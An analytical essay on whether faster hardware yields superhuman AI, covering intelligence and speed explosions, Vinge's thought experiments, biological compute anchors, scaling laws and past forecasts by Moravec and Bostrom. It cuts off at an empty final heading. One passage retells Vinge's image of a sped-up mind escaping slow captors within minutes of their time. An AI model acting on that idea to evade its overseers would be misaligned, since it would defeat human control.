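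I. J. Good thought that going from human-level intelligence to something far beyond it would be cheap. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, because it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that for twice the money, the machine could be ultraintelligent.

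Good doesn't explain what the extra money would buy. If it bought twice as much of the same hardware, the result would be two human-level minds or, at best, one that thinks twice as fast. Neither would meet Good's definition, which requires far surpassing Einstein at physics. His remark is more plausible if the money pays for a better design, or if a brain with twice as many neurons is much more intelligent. He wondered whether some whales might be ultraintelligent, because they have about three times as many neurons as people, but the elephant's brain is a reason to doubt that having more neurons is enough.

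### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

Good also argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an intelligence explosion. Chalmers distinguishes it from a speed explosion, an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and human-level AI systems take over the work of designing them. The first doubling takes these systems two years. They then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, the fourth three months, and so on. If nothing else slowed them down, they would complete every doubling within four years of starting.

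Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, but that they would work well together. In his example, each generation of machines is twice as fast as the one before and 10 per cent more intelligent. After ten generations, the machines would be about 1,000 times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent. The extra intelligence comes entirely from the 10 per cent gain, which he assumes separately from the speedup. Without that gain, the tenth generation would be the original mind running about 1,000 times as fast.

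He accepts that physical limits would eventually stop the process. Manufacturing might stop it much earlier. Designers who think 1,000 times faster than people would finish two years' work in about 17 hours, and a factory would then have to make and install the new chips about as quickly to keep up.

Chalmers doesn't think brain emulation would by itself lead to machines more intelligent than people, because a more accurate copy of a brain isn't a more intelligent one. But fast emulations might do the research that leads to such machines much sooner than we could. Bostrom likewise thinks a speed superintelligence could eventually create a quality superintelligence. This is probably the best argument that speed would lead to higher quality, but it works only if a better design exists and human-level researchers can find it.

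### Vinge's dog

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity", but he thought it could still be dangerous. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would probably find a way out within several years of their own time, which would be a few minutes for the captors.

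Vinge thought that "strong superhumanity" would require more than a faster clock. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. It almost certainly would not, since a dog could study a page of algebra for that long and still not understand it.

The dog example shows that speed alone would not make every kind of mind more intelligent, but the same may not be true of people. Human brains have changed little in the last ten thousand years, yet people now do calculus and build aircraft, because each generation wrote down or taught what it had learned and the next one started from there. A dog that learns to open a gate cannot leave instructions for other dogs. So there is good evidence that human minds can reach entirely new kinds of understanding when they have more time, but no such evidence for dogs.

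People can also follow written rules that they don't understand, as Turing did when he played chess by working through his procedure. With enough paper and patience, a person could in principle carry out any computer program this way, including one for a mind much better than their own. This makes the boundary between speed and quality less sharp for people than for dogs, although somebody would have to give the person the program. Running it this way would also be very slow. A person who normally did one operation per second would still need about 32 years to carry out 10<sup>15</sup> operations if they were sped up a million times.

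A defender of Vinge could answer that human knowledge came from billions of people with different talents, and that one mind might run out of ideas. Vinge thought that a sped-up mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He also wrote that a mind whose capacity never grew would resemble a "repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. At a million times human speed, a mind would reach that point in about a day, since three thousand years would pass in about 26 hours. Both estimates are guesses, because nobody has lived that long. Even if he is right, engineers could restart the mind from an earlier copy and give it the notes it had made before the restart.

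It is also uncertain how many discoveries thousands of years of extra study would produce. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of important advances to estimate that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guesses that the number of scientists rose by about as much, so the total hardly changed. The count is informal and may miss recent work whose importance has not yet been recognised. The commenter blames poor organisation, because scientists cannot keep up with everything their colleagues publish, which a fast mind would have much less trouble doing.

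Another commenter, who had worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), blames the shortage of easy discoveries. The first experiments needed little more than a piece of graphene with a few wires attached, but later ones needed several layers of material in exact positions, all perfectly smooth. If he is right, a fast mind would also find each discovery harder than the one before.

### When the surroundings speed up too

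The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a society of minds that live as software in a virtual world. If engineers used extra computing power to speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, nothing would change for the inhabitants. Their conversations, arguments and inventions would follow in the same order, and they would notice the speedup only if they could see the outside world, which would appear to slow down.

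This is a good argument that speed and intelligence are different things, but we can learn little from it about whether the inhabitants would surpass the people outside. A society running a million times faster would do another thousand years of science in nine hours of outside time. People outside could record what happened and play it back slowly enough to follow, but one day's recording would take more than 2,700 years to watch.

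Hutter also considers what happens if only the mind speeds up. It then has more time to think about each observation, and he expects it to make better decisions. But it also receives less new information for each hour of its own thinking, so the extra thinking may help only up to a point. A detective with three clues might do better after a week's thought than after a minute's, but if the clues fit two suspects equally well, more thought won't identify the culprit.

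Some tasks have an obvious limit on performance. Hutter's example is noughts and crosses, where a player who never makes a mistake cannot improve. He doubts that people are already close to the best possible performance in the world at large, and he observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. This is a reason to expect that better minds than ours are possible, but the comparison with dogs suggests that the improvement would have to come from something other than speed.

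### Waiting for experiments

The writer Kevin Kelly makes a more practical objection in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that people can solve problems just by thinking about them hard enough. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, he argues, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations can replace some experiments, but somebody has to test them against the real world, which also takes time.

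To a mind running a million times faster than a human's, a one-day experiment would seem to last about 2,700 years. Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much such waiting would limit the mind's advantage. If a research project is 90 per cent thinking and 10 per cent waiting for experiments, the faster mind would finish it just under ten times as fast as a human would. If half the time goes on waiting, it would finish only about twice as fast.

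These shares aren't fixed, though. A scientist with centuries to plan could choose more informative experiments, get more out of old data and run many tests at once. Kelly accepts that a very intelligent machine would speed up science, and mainly disputes the idea that it would solve everything within days. Human scientists have to wait for the same experiments, so slow experiments limit a fast mind's lead over people in biology but don't prevent it.

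Mathematics needs hardly any experiments, so a fast mind could make progress there almost as quickly as it could think. Programming is less straightforward, because programmers have to run their programs. To a mind a million times faster than ours, a processor with two billion cycles per second would seem to run at only 2,000 cycles per second, and a one-second test would seem to take eleven and a half days. Progress could still look rapid to people outside if the tests were short. But a month spent training a large AI model would feel like 82,000 years. AI research can therefore involve slow experiments too, which is another reason to doubt that a speed explosion would go as smoothly as Solomonoff's series of halvings.

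### The program that both sides assume

Everyone in this debate starts with a program that is already at least as capable as a person. Bostrom imagines speeding up a copy of a human brain, and Vinge imagines speeding up the reader. Good supposes that engineers have already built a human-level machine before he considers doubling its cost, and Kelly's machine is smarter than a human from the start. If Bostrom is completely right about speed, a human-level program on a fast enough machine would surpass people, but a fast machine wouldn't necessarily have such a program.

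Chalmers separates these two questions by making the arrival of human-level AI a separate premise. In 2010 he thought software was the biggest obstacle to it, so he considered hardware trends a poor guide to when it would arrive.

Vinge expected developing the software to take many false starts and much experimentation, so he concluded that human-level machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If so, the first human-level program might run faster than a person almost as soon as it existed, but researchers would still have to find it first.

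## Whether computing power can produce the program

Turing hoped to avoid decades of hand programming by writing a simpler program that could learn. If a machine does the learning, finding the program is itself a computation, and faster hardware should finish it sooner. Someone who argues this way can accept most of what McCarthy and Allen said about missing software, and reply that a machine with enough computing power will find it.

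### Training as a search

Suppose a program has one adjustable weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. Its only training example is that the input 2 should give 6. If w starts at 1, the program outputs 2, which is 4 too low. Gradient descent calculates which way to change w to reduce the squared error, and takes a step in that direction. With a step size of 0.1, w goes from 1 to 2.6, then to 2.92, and soon settles very close to 3, a value that no programmer had to write into the program.

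Training a large model works the same way with billions of weights. If each of a billion weights had only two possible settings, there would be 2<sup>1,000,000,000</sup> combinations, far too many for any computer to try. Gradient descent avoids this search by calculating a useful direction for every weight at once.

Even the one-weight search needed an example, a measure of error and a rule for changing the weight. If the example had paired 2 with 8, the search would have found a weight of 4 with the same amount of computing.

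### Learning Go from nothing but the rules

The clearest case of computing power producing a program is AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). It learned without any human games, starting from a neural network with random weights. For each board position, the network produced a probability for every move and an estimate of who would win.

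Before each move, the program used the network to guide 1,600 simulated continuations. The move it chose after this search was usually better than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network's weights so that its guesses better matched the moves chosen by the search, and its forecasts better matched the games' results. The improved network made later searches stronger, which gave it better moves to learn from. After three days and about 4.9 million games against itself, the program won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

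If a game lasts about 200 moves, the program ran roughly 1.6 trillion simulations. Go has about 2 × 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, far too many to try, so the method depended on the network's ability to apply what it learned from one position to others.

AlphaGo Zero also had exact rules, which let a computer play whole games without a physical board, and a clear score, which determined the winner. At an hour per game, one robot would have needed about 560 years to play 4.9 million games. Reviewing a paper for *Nature* has no such rules or score, so a machine can't practise it against itself in the same way.

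### Running evolution again

Natural selection produced human brains without exact rules or a written score. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments based on this. Moravec's is that if a blind process produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. The other is that a fast enough computer could repeat the process by generating variations on simulated creatures and keeping the most successful ones.

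To estimate the computing this would take, they count neurons. The world has about 10<sup>19</sup> insects, and giving each one a fruit fly's 100,000 neurons makes 10<sup>24</sup>. They add a factor of ten for other animals, which gives 10<sup>25</sup>. Simulating one neuron might take anywhere from about one FLOP/s, in a model that treats groups of neurons together, to 10<sup>10</sup>, in a very detailed one. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year of computing multiplies everything by a billion:

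10<sup>25</sup> neurons × 1 to 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s.

Shulman and Bostrom give the low end as 10<sup>31</sup>, which doesn't follow from the inputs they list. The difference hardly matters in practice, because an installation of 40,000 Rubin chips has a peak of 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, and even 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP/s would take about 60 trillion installations.

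Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a 2020 draft report on AI forecasting for the funder Open Philanthropy. The report compares the training compute for a transformative AI system with several quantities from biology, which she calls biological anchors. The research institute Epoch AI defines her evolution anchor as all the computation that evolution has performed since the first neurons. Her median was about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP in total. The figures above are rates, and a year at 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP/s comes to about 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, so her median is close to the low end of the earlier range.

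Nearly all of this computation took place in tiny animals. Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra could ignore every animal except nematodes, which are small worms, because the others amounted to a rounding error. For example, 10<sup>21</sup> worms each performing 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds (about 300 million years) would reach her total. The 40,000 Rubin chips would need about 20 trillion years to reach it.

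An engineer could probably produce intelligence much more efficiently than evolution, which wasn't aimed at it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of natural selection went into other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and a larger brain can be a disadvantage if it needs more food or takes longer to mature. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody knows which.

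That uncertainty makes the total nearly useless as a forecast. A saving of five orders of magnitude would reduce it from 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP to 10<sup>36</sup>, which would still take the 40,000 chips about 200 million years. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude would reduce the total to 10<sup>16</sup>, which a single chip could do in under three seconds.

The estimates also leave out the creatures' surroundings. Evolution happened in a real physical world, but a programmer has to simulate one. A simple artificial world might be enough, or even better, if it rewarded reasoning more directly than nature does. But somebody would have to design it, and a bad design might reward a trick that has nothing to do with intelligence. Using robots in the real world would avoid the simulation, but Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating the important steps might then take millions of years.

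### Whether evolution was lucky

Repeating evolution once would be enough only if intelligence tends to evolve on planets like ours. Even if it evolved on just one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life, any intelligent observers would find themselves on a planet where it had. Because of this observation selection effect, our own existence may tell us little about how easily intelligence evolves.

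Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Imagine that God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, someone who knows only this and finds that they exist should think tails is a hundred times more likely than heads. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, they should consider heads and tails equally likely, since everyone created would find that they exist in either case.

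The Self-Indication Assumption strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that the assumption can overwhelm almost any evidence against that view, which some people will take as a reason to reject it. Without the assumption, we have to look for evidence that we wouldn't be certain to find just because we exist.

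Moravec's example of the octopus suggests that getting from a primitive nervous system to an octopus's brain was not a fluke. We were bound to find intelligence in our own lineage, however unlikely it was to evolve, but we weren't bound to find it in octopuses, whose ancestors separated from ours at least 560 million years ago. The common ancestor already had a nervous system, though, so the octopus doesn't show that nervous systems evolve easily. It also doesn't show that an octopus's kind of brain could develop into one like ours.

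The timing of our evolution is also evidence of how many very unlikely steps intelligence required. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and might stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. If intelligence needed n such steps in sequence, the chance of completing them by time t would be roughly proportional to t<sup>n</sup>. Among planets that finish within 5.6 billion years, the share that finish as early as we did is then about (4.5/5.6)<sup>n</sup>. With seven steps that is about a fifth, but with fifty it is one in 56,000. There were therefore probably only a few such steps, and by the same model at most one in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

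But this limits only the number of hard steps, so a single step could have been hard enough to make intelligence extremely rare. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that these selection effects weaken the argument from evolution without defeating it. Their conclusion seems fair for the evolution of brains from early nervous systems, since octopuses evolved complex brains independently of vertebrates, but less so for the steps before that.

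### A lifetime of learning

A much smaller estimate counts only what one brain does while it grows up. If the brain's work takes 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, then a billion seconds, or about 32 years, comes to

10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

A single Rubin chip at its peak rate would need about eight years for this, and 40,000 of them would need less than two hours. Cotra's lifetime anchor covers the same 32 years, but her median was about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, partly because things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. She gave this anchor only 5 per cent of the weight in her forecast.

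The calculation leaves out what the genome supplies. A newborn's brain starts with inherited structure rather than random weights, and that structure affects what it can learn. A chimpanzee raised in a human family hears much the same speech as the children but never learns to talk.

The lifetime figure of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP estimates the computing needed to use a human-like learning program once somebody has it. One defence of the figure is that the genome corresponds to the code engineers write before training starts, which is short and takes almost no computing to run. But even short code has to be found, and the figure doesn't include evolution's search for it.

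People also learn from far less language than engineers use to train a large language model. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 350 million words in 32 years. The senses supply much more data than language does, but nobody yet knows how to build a machine that learns to talk as well from the same experience.

Each way of producing a program needs something besides computing power.

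| Route | Objective | Data or environment | Learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play in Go | Win the game | Exact rules that a computer can simulate | Imitate the search's choices and predict the winner |
| Evolution | Survive and reproduce | The natural world | Mutation and selection |
| A human lifetime | Inborn drives, and goals learned later | The world and other people | Largely unknown |
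| Training a language model | Predict the next token | Text, mostly by people | Gradient descent |

### More computing with the same data

For language models, researchers have measured what happens when computing grows but the data don't. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the results, including those that led to their model Chinchilla, with the formula

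L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>.

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never completely predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having too small a model and too little data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a graph in the original paper and found that the published values fitted them poorly. The stated margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula is

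L = 1.817 + 482/N<sup>0.348</sup> + 2,085/D<sup>0.366</sup>.

If there are only 10<sup>12</sup> tokens of text, the last term is about 0.085, however large the model is. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOPs, so each row below uses ten times as much computing as the one before.

| Weights (N) | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>9</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 2.259 |
| 10<sup>10</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2.063 |
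| 10<sup>11</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.974 |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.935 |
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.917 |
| Without limit | Without limit | 1.902 |

Even with unlimited computing, the loss never gets below 1.902, which is above E. With ten times as much text, a model with 10<sup>12</sup> weights would reach 1.886 using the same 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as the last finite row. In this example, more data would therefore lower the loss further than any amount of extra hardware could with the original text.

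The floor is less certain than it looks in the table. The largest models in the fit had about 16 billion weights, so the bottom rows are extrapolations. The formula also assumes that the model is trained on each token only once, but training on the same text a few times helps almost as much as new text. It is also unclear what a difference of 0.085 in loss means for ability, since predicting text slightly better could require understanding something difficult.

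Money can buy some kinds of data. In the comments on Holden Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), one reader calculated that a company spending ten billion dollars on a training run could spend a tenth as much to have 2,000 professionals prepare data for five years. Another replied that this works for translations or labelled videos, but that nobody knows what data would teach a machine the hardest human tasks. Luckily, huge quantities of text for predicting the next word already existed.

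### Data that a model makes for itself

A model can also generate its own training data, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing games. Whether this helps depends on where the new information comes from. The short rules of Go determine which moves are good, so a machine can work out much of this by computing. Computing alone often can't establish facts about the physical world, which is why Kelly thought science has to wait for experiments.

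Programming is close to Go in this respect, because a computer can run a program and check the result. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a language model invent small programming puzzles, such as working out a program's output or finding an input that produces a given result. A Python interpreter checked the answers, and the model learned from both setting and solving the puzzles. It became slightly better at mathematics and programming than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. The title is a little misleading, though, because the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text before it set any puzzles.

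Researchers dispute how much new ability this kind of training creates. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after training on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems with many attempts. Training seemed mostly to make the models more likely to use solutions they could already reach. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained for longer on more varied tasks and reported correct answers to some problems that the original model never solved. The limit may therefore depend partly on the amount of computing used in training, but both experiments used tasks with a reliable check.

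Ordinary text has no such check. If engineers repeatedly train models on the previous model's unfiltered output, rare facts and phrases gradually disappear. But generated text can help when it draws out connections in existing text. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to existing ones, then trained on both. This worked better than repeating the original documents and achieved a good part of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much real text. More computing power therefore seems able to ease the data limit, though the experiment doesn't show that a model can keep improving this way indefinitely.

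### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects estimating how much computation an artificial mind needs from how much a brain uses in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines use energy very differently from brains, and he expects them to use computation just as differently. Basing the estimate on the computation done by evolution instead of by one brain doesn't solve this problem, because human researchers don't search for designs the way evolution does.

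Yudkowsky thinks the computing power needed for human-level AI depends on how much people know about building it. Biology provides only one figure, and it applies to evolution, a very unusual designer. As knowledge grows, the requirement falls, and Yudkowsky is confident that it could fall below what the brain uses, partly because the brain has a low serial speed and many slow processors often can't replace a fast one.

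He also doubts that better methods reduce the computing a task needs at a steady rate. If they did, he argues, one should be able to build a professional-level Go program with the methods of 2006 and perhaps 8 to 16 times as much computing as AlphaGo used, which seems very unlikely. Measurements of the SAT solver Grasp show the same problem, since it gained almost nothing from twenty years of faster hardware.

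Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that the comparison with 20 watts fails because AI performance has risen steadily with computing but not with power consumption. If it had also risen steadily with power consumption, and machines had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power, he would take a forecast based on watts seriously too. This is a sensible answer, but it relies on the observed trend in AI, so the forecast depends much less on the biological total.

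His main reply was that Cotra's figures are better understood as a soft upper limit than as a prediction. Cotra had written in her report that by the time one expensive route to advanced AI becomes affordable, somebody may well take that route or a cheaper one. On this reading, Yudkowsky's point that better ideas would reduce the cost is not an objection, because it only means AI could arrive sooner.

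An upper limit on the computing power needed still has to be based on a method that would work. Yudkowsky thought that scaling up the designs of 2021 would probably stop helping not far beyond GPT-3, the leading language model of the time. Neither Karnofsky nor Cotra treated computing power as enough by itself. Karnofsky thought something similar to those designs had a good chance of working, but he assumed decades of further innovations and new training environments. Cotra warned that a lack of suitable datasets could hold AI back in the short term after the computing became affordable.

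Five years later, Alexander judged that the trends had mostly held and that the change of approach Yudkowsky expected had not happened. He considers the models that reason at length before answering, which appeared around 2024, important but too small to count as that change. But he now thinks Cotra's central date, in the 2050s, is much too late. Her largest error was to underestimate how quickly algorithms would improve, which Yudkowsky had said was much harder to measure than hardware.

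## What happened once machines passed the estimates for the brain

If a lack of computing power mainly held machines back, they should have started to match people around the time they reached the brain's rate of operation. Supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of that rate, 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second, more than twenty years ago, so we can test this prediction.

### When supercomputers and chips got there

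The usual record of supercomputer speeds is the TOP500 list, which comes out twice a year and ranks machines by how fast they solve a very large set of equations with 64-bit numbers. TOP500 (2005) recorded a machine above 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s in June 2005. TOP500 (2008) recorded the first above 10<sup>15</sup> three years later, and by TOP500 (2018) the fastest machine was above 10<sup>17</sup>. The last column gives the first NVIDIA chip to reach each speed on 16-bit numbers, which take much less work to compute with.

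| Speed (FLOP/s) | Estimate for the brain | Supercomputer | Single chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | Moravec, 1998 | BlueGene/L, 2005 | V100, 2017 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | Carlsmith, 2020 (probably enough) | Roadrunner, 2008 | Blackwell, 2024 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | Bostrom, 1998 | Summit, 2018 | None yet |

BlueGene/L doubled in size during 2005 and reached 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s by November, when, according to TOP500, no other machine had passed 10<sup>14</sup>. eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* reported that BlueGene/L was nearly three times as fast as an average human brain. Dividing its speed by Moravec's estimate gives the same ratio.

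When a chip reaches 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s depends on the precision of the numbers it uses. The fastest chip in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* reached about 9 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. 32-bit speeds doubled every 2.3 years, so at that rate reaching 10<sup>15</sup> would take another eight years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises "Huang's law", a claim about rapid progress named after NVIDIA's chief executive, for comparing older 16-bit speeds with newer 4-bit ones. Mixing precisions in this way gives an estimate of progress nearly twice as high as the paper's own.

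LineShine, in Shenzhen, is the fastest machine in TOP500 (2026), at 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, and was still in first place in November, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). If a brain needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, that speed equals 2,200 brains, although LineShine draws nearly a thousand times as much power as 2,200 brains would. On a second test, which spends much more of its time fetching scattered data, LineShine reaches only 2.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, or 22 brains. On a third, which allows lower precision, it reaches the equivalent of about 7,900 brains. If a brain needs 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s instead, even the third result is less than one per cent of a brain.

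AI installations are faster still because they use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. At peak speed, the 40,000 Rubin chips in NVIDIA's planned installation would match the estimated speed of 160,000 brains, or 32,000 if the chips achieved a fifth of their peak.

### Moravec's forecasts

In 1976 Moravec expected that within ten years, a million dollars would buy a million times the power of a PDP-10, or about 10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second. In 1998 he recalled that a typical AI workstation in the mid-1980s cost about $10,000 and performed a million instructions per second. At that price, a million dollars would have bought a hundred workstations with a combined speed of about 10<sup>8</sup> instructions per second, a ten-thousandth of his forecast.

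His starting price of $1,000 for nearly the speed of a PDP-10 was also too low, because he assumed buying processors and memory in bulk. A complete personal computer of about that speed didn't cost as little as $1,000 until 1990.

Two years later, Moravec was more cautious about hardware. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) expected a computer powerful enough for human equivalence to cost ten million dollars by the start of the next century. This was close, as IBM was building a machine for 2000 that would perform 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second for $85 million, or $8.5 million for each 10<sup>12</sup>. By then, though, he had raised his estimate of what a brain needs to 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second.

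Moravec also predicted "truly smart machines by 2010", by comparing technology with evolution. Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, another 300 million to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach people. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920, electronic computers by 1950 and, in his view, semi-intelligent machines by 1980. Each step had taken thirty years, so he expected the next to end in 2010. The prediction failed, and the method was never strong, since it relied on three dates and on Moravec's own judgement that the machines of 1980 were equal to simple vertebrates.

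Moravec's 1998 forecast for hardware has been much more accurate. He expected the largest supercomputers to have more than enough power for a human mind within a decade, and BlueGene/L passed his figure in seven years. He expected a $1,000 machine to have the same power in the 2020s. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace 2015) put the price of computing at the time at about $3 per billion FLOP/s, compared with about $1 on Moravec's curve. At $3, matching his estimate for the brain would have cost $300,000.

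The best value in Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* is 3.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> bit-operations per second per dollar, for Google's TPU v6e chip. Bit-operations are the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, so for 16-bit numbers this is about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second per dollar. A thousand dollars' worth of the chip would therefore perform about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, twice Moravec's figure. His forecast looks about right, although this calculation counts only the chip at its peak speed and he meant a whole computer running ordinary instructions.

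### Bostrom's forecasts

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. He assumed that speeds would double every 12 to 18 months, reaching 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second between 2004 and 2008 and 10<sup>17</sup> between 2015 and 2024. Both forecasts came true. Speeds doubled about every 15 months on average from his starting point to Summit, but only about every 23 months from Summit to LineShine, so a longer forecast would have been less accurate.

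Bostrom's predictions about software were much less successful. His "wild guess" was that by about 2012, neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough for engineers to copy them. There was a breakthrough in neural networks in 2012, but it used back-propagation, which Bostrom had expected to fail. He thought the method worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but became far too slow for larger ones. He also doubted that anyone could supply the detailed corrections it needs, except for a few specialised tasks. Ordinary text supplies these corrections for language models, because the next word in a document serves as the right answer.

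Bostrom later added notes to the paper. In October 2005 he reported that BlueGene/L had exceeded Moravec's estimate and that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In March 2008 he again reported no major breakthrough, and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent.

### Fast machines without the programs

In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom wrote that the AI of the 1960s and 1970s could not possibly have succeeded because its hardware was "pitifully inadequate". That may be true, but by the same estimates the hardware of 2005 was adequate, and for many years afterwards no machine came close to doing the range of things a person can do. This suggests that something other than hardware was holding AI back. AI Impacts pointed out that if we had thoroughly passed brain-level hardware, we might expect to wait longer for human-level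 AI.

Someone who thinks computing power matters most can reasonably reply that AI researchers weren't using these machines. BlueGene/L and Roadrunner belonged to American nuclear-weapons laboratories. Moravec had said in 1998 that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to make one artificial person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Hanson asked whether AI was supposed to depend on the median researcher's computer or on the fastest one available to any researcher (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). The median researcher's computer did not pass 10<sup>14</sup> until about 2017, when a single chip could do it. Large language models followed within a few years, which fits Moravec's view quite well.

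But the breakthrough of 2012 needed far less computing power than that. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), trained their image classifier in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Together the cards could perform about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. BlueGene/L had been about ninety times faster seven years earlier, so enough computing power for this result existed well before anyone achieved it. The cards made that much power affordable for a small university group.

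McCarthy's slow-run test can also be reversed to ask whether an old supercomputer could have run a modern program. The models with 32 billion weights that attempt school competition problems need about 6 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP per token. At its measured speed, Roadrunner could have produced some 16,000 tokens per second, shared among many replies, and even at one per cent of that speed it would have produced 160. The weights take up 64 gigabytes, and the largest supercomputers already had a thousand gigabytes of memory in 1998. Roadrunner could therefore have run these models in 2008, before anyone had developed them.

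However, Roadrunner could not have trained the leading models in any reasonable time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which would have taken Roadrunner about 650 years. The hardware of 2008 was therefore fast enough to run such a program, but hundreds of times too slow to produce one by the method that later worked.

Training compute is therefore worth tracking too. In the table, a human lifetime counts as 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, assuming the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.

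| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP, Epoch AI's estimates) | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 500 |

Models became useful for a wide range of tasks at around the time their training computation passed the estimate for one human lifetime, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That gives the estimate some support, but GPT-4's training used twenty times as much, and it still could not do most of what an adult can. Either a brain learns much more from each operation than these models do, or 10<sup>24</sup> is too low. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor was 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, and even Grok 4 used only a twentieth of that.

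### What the newest systems can do

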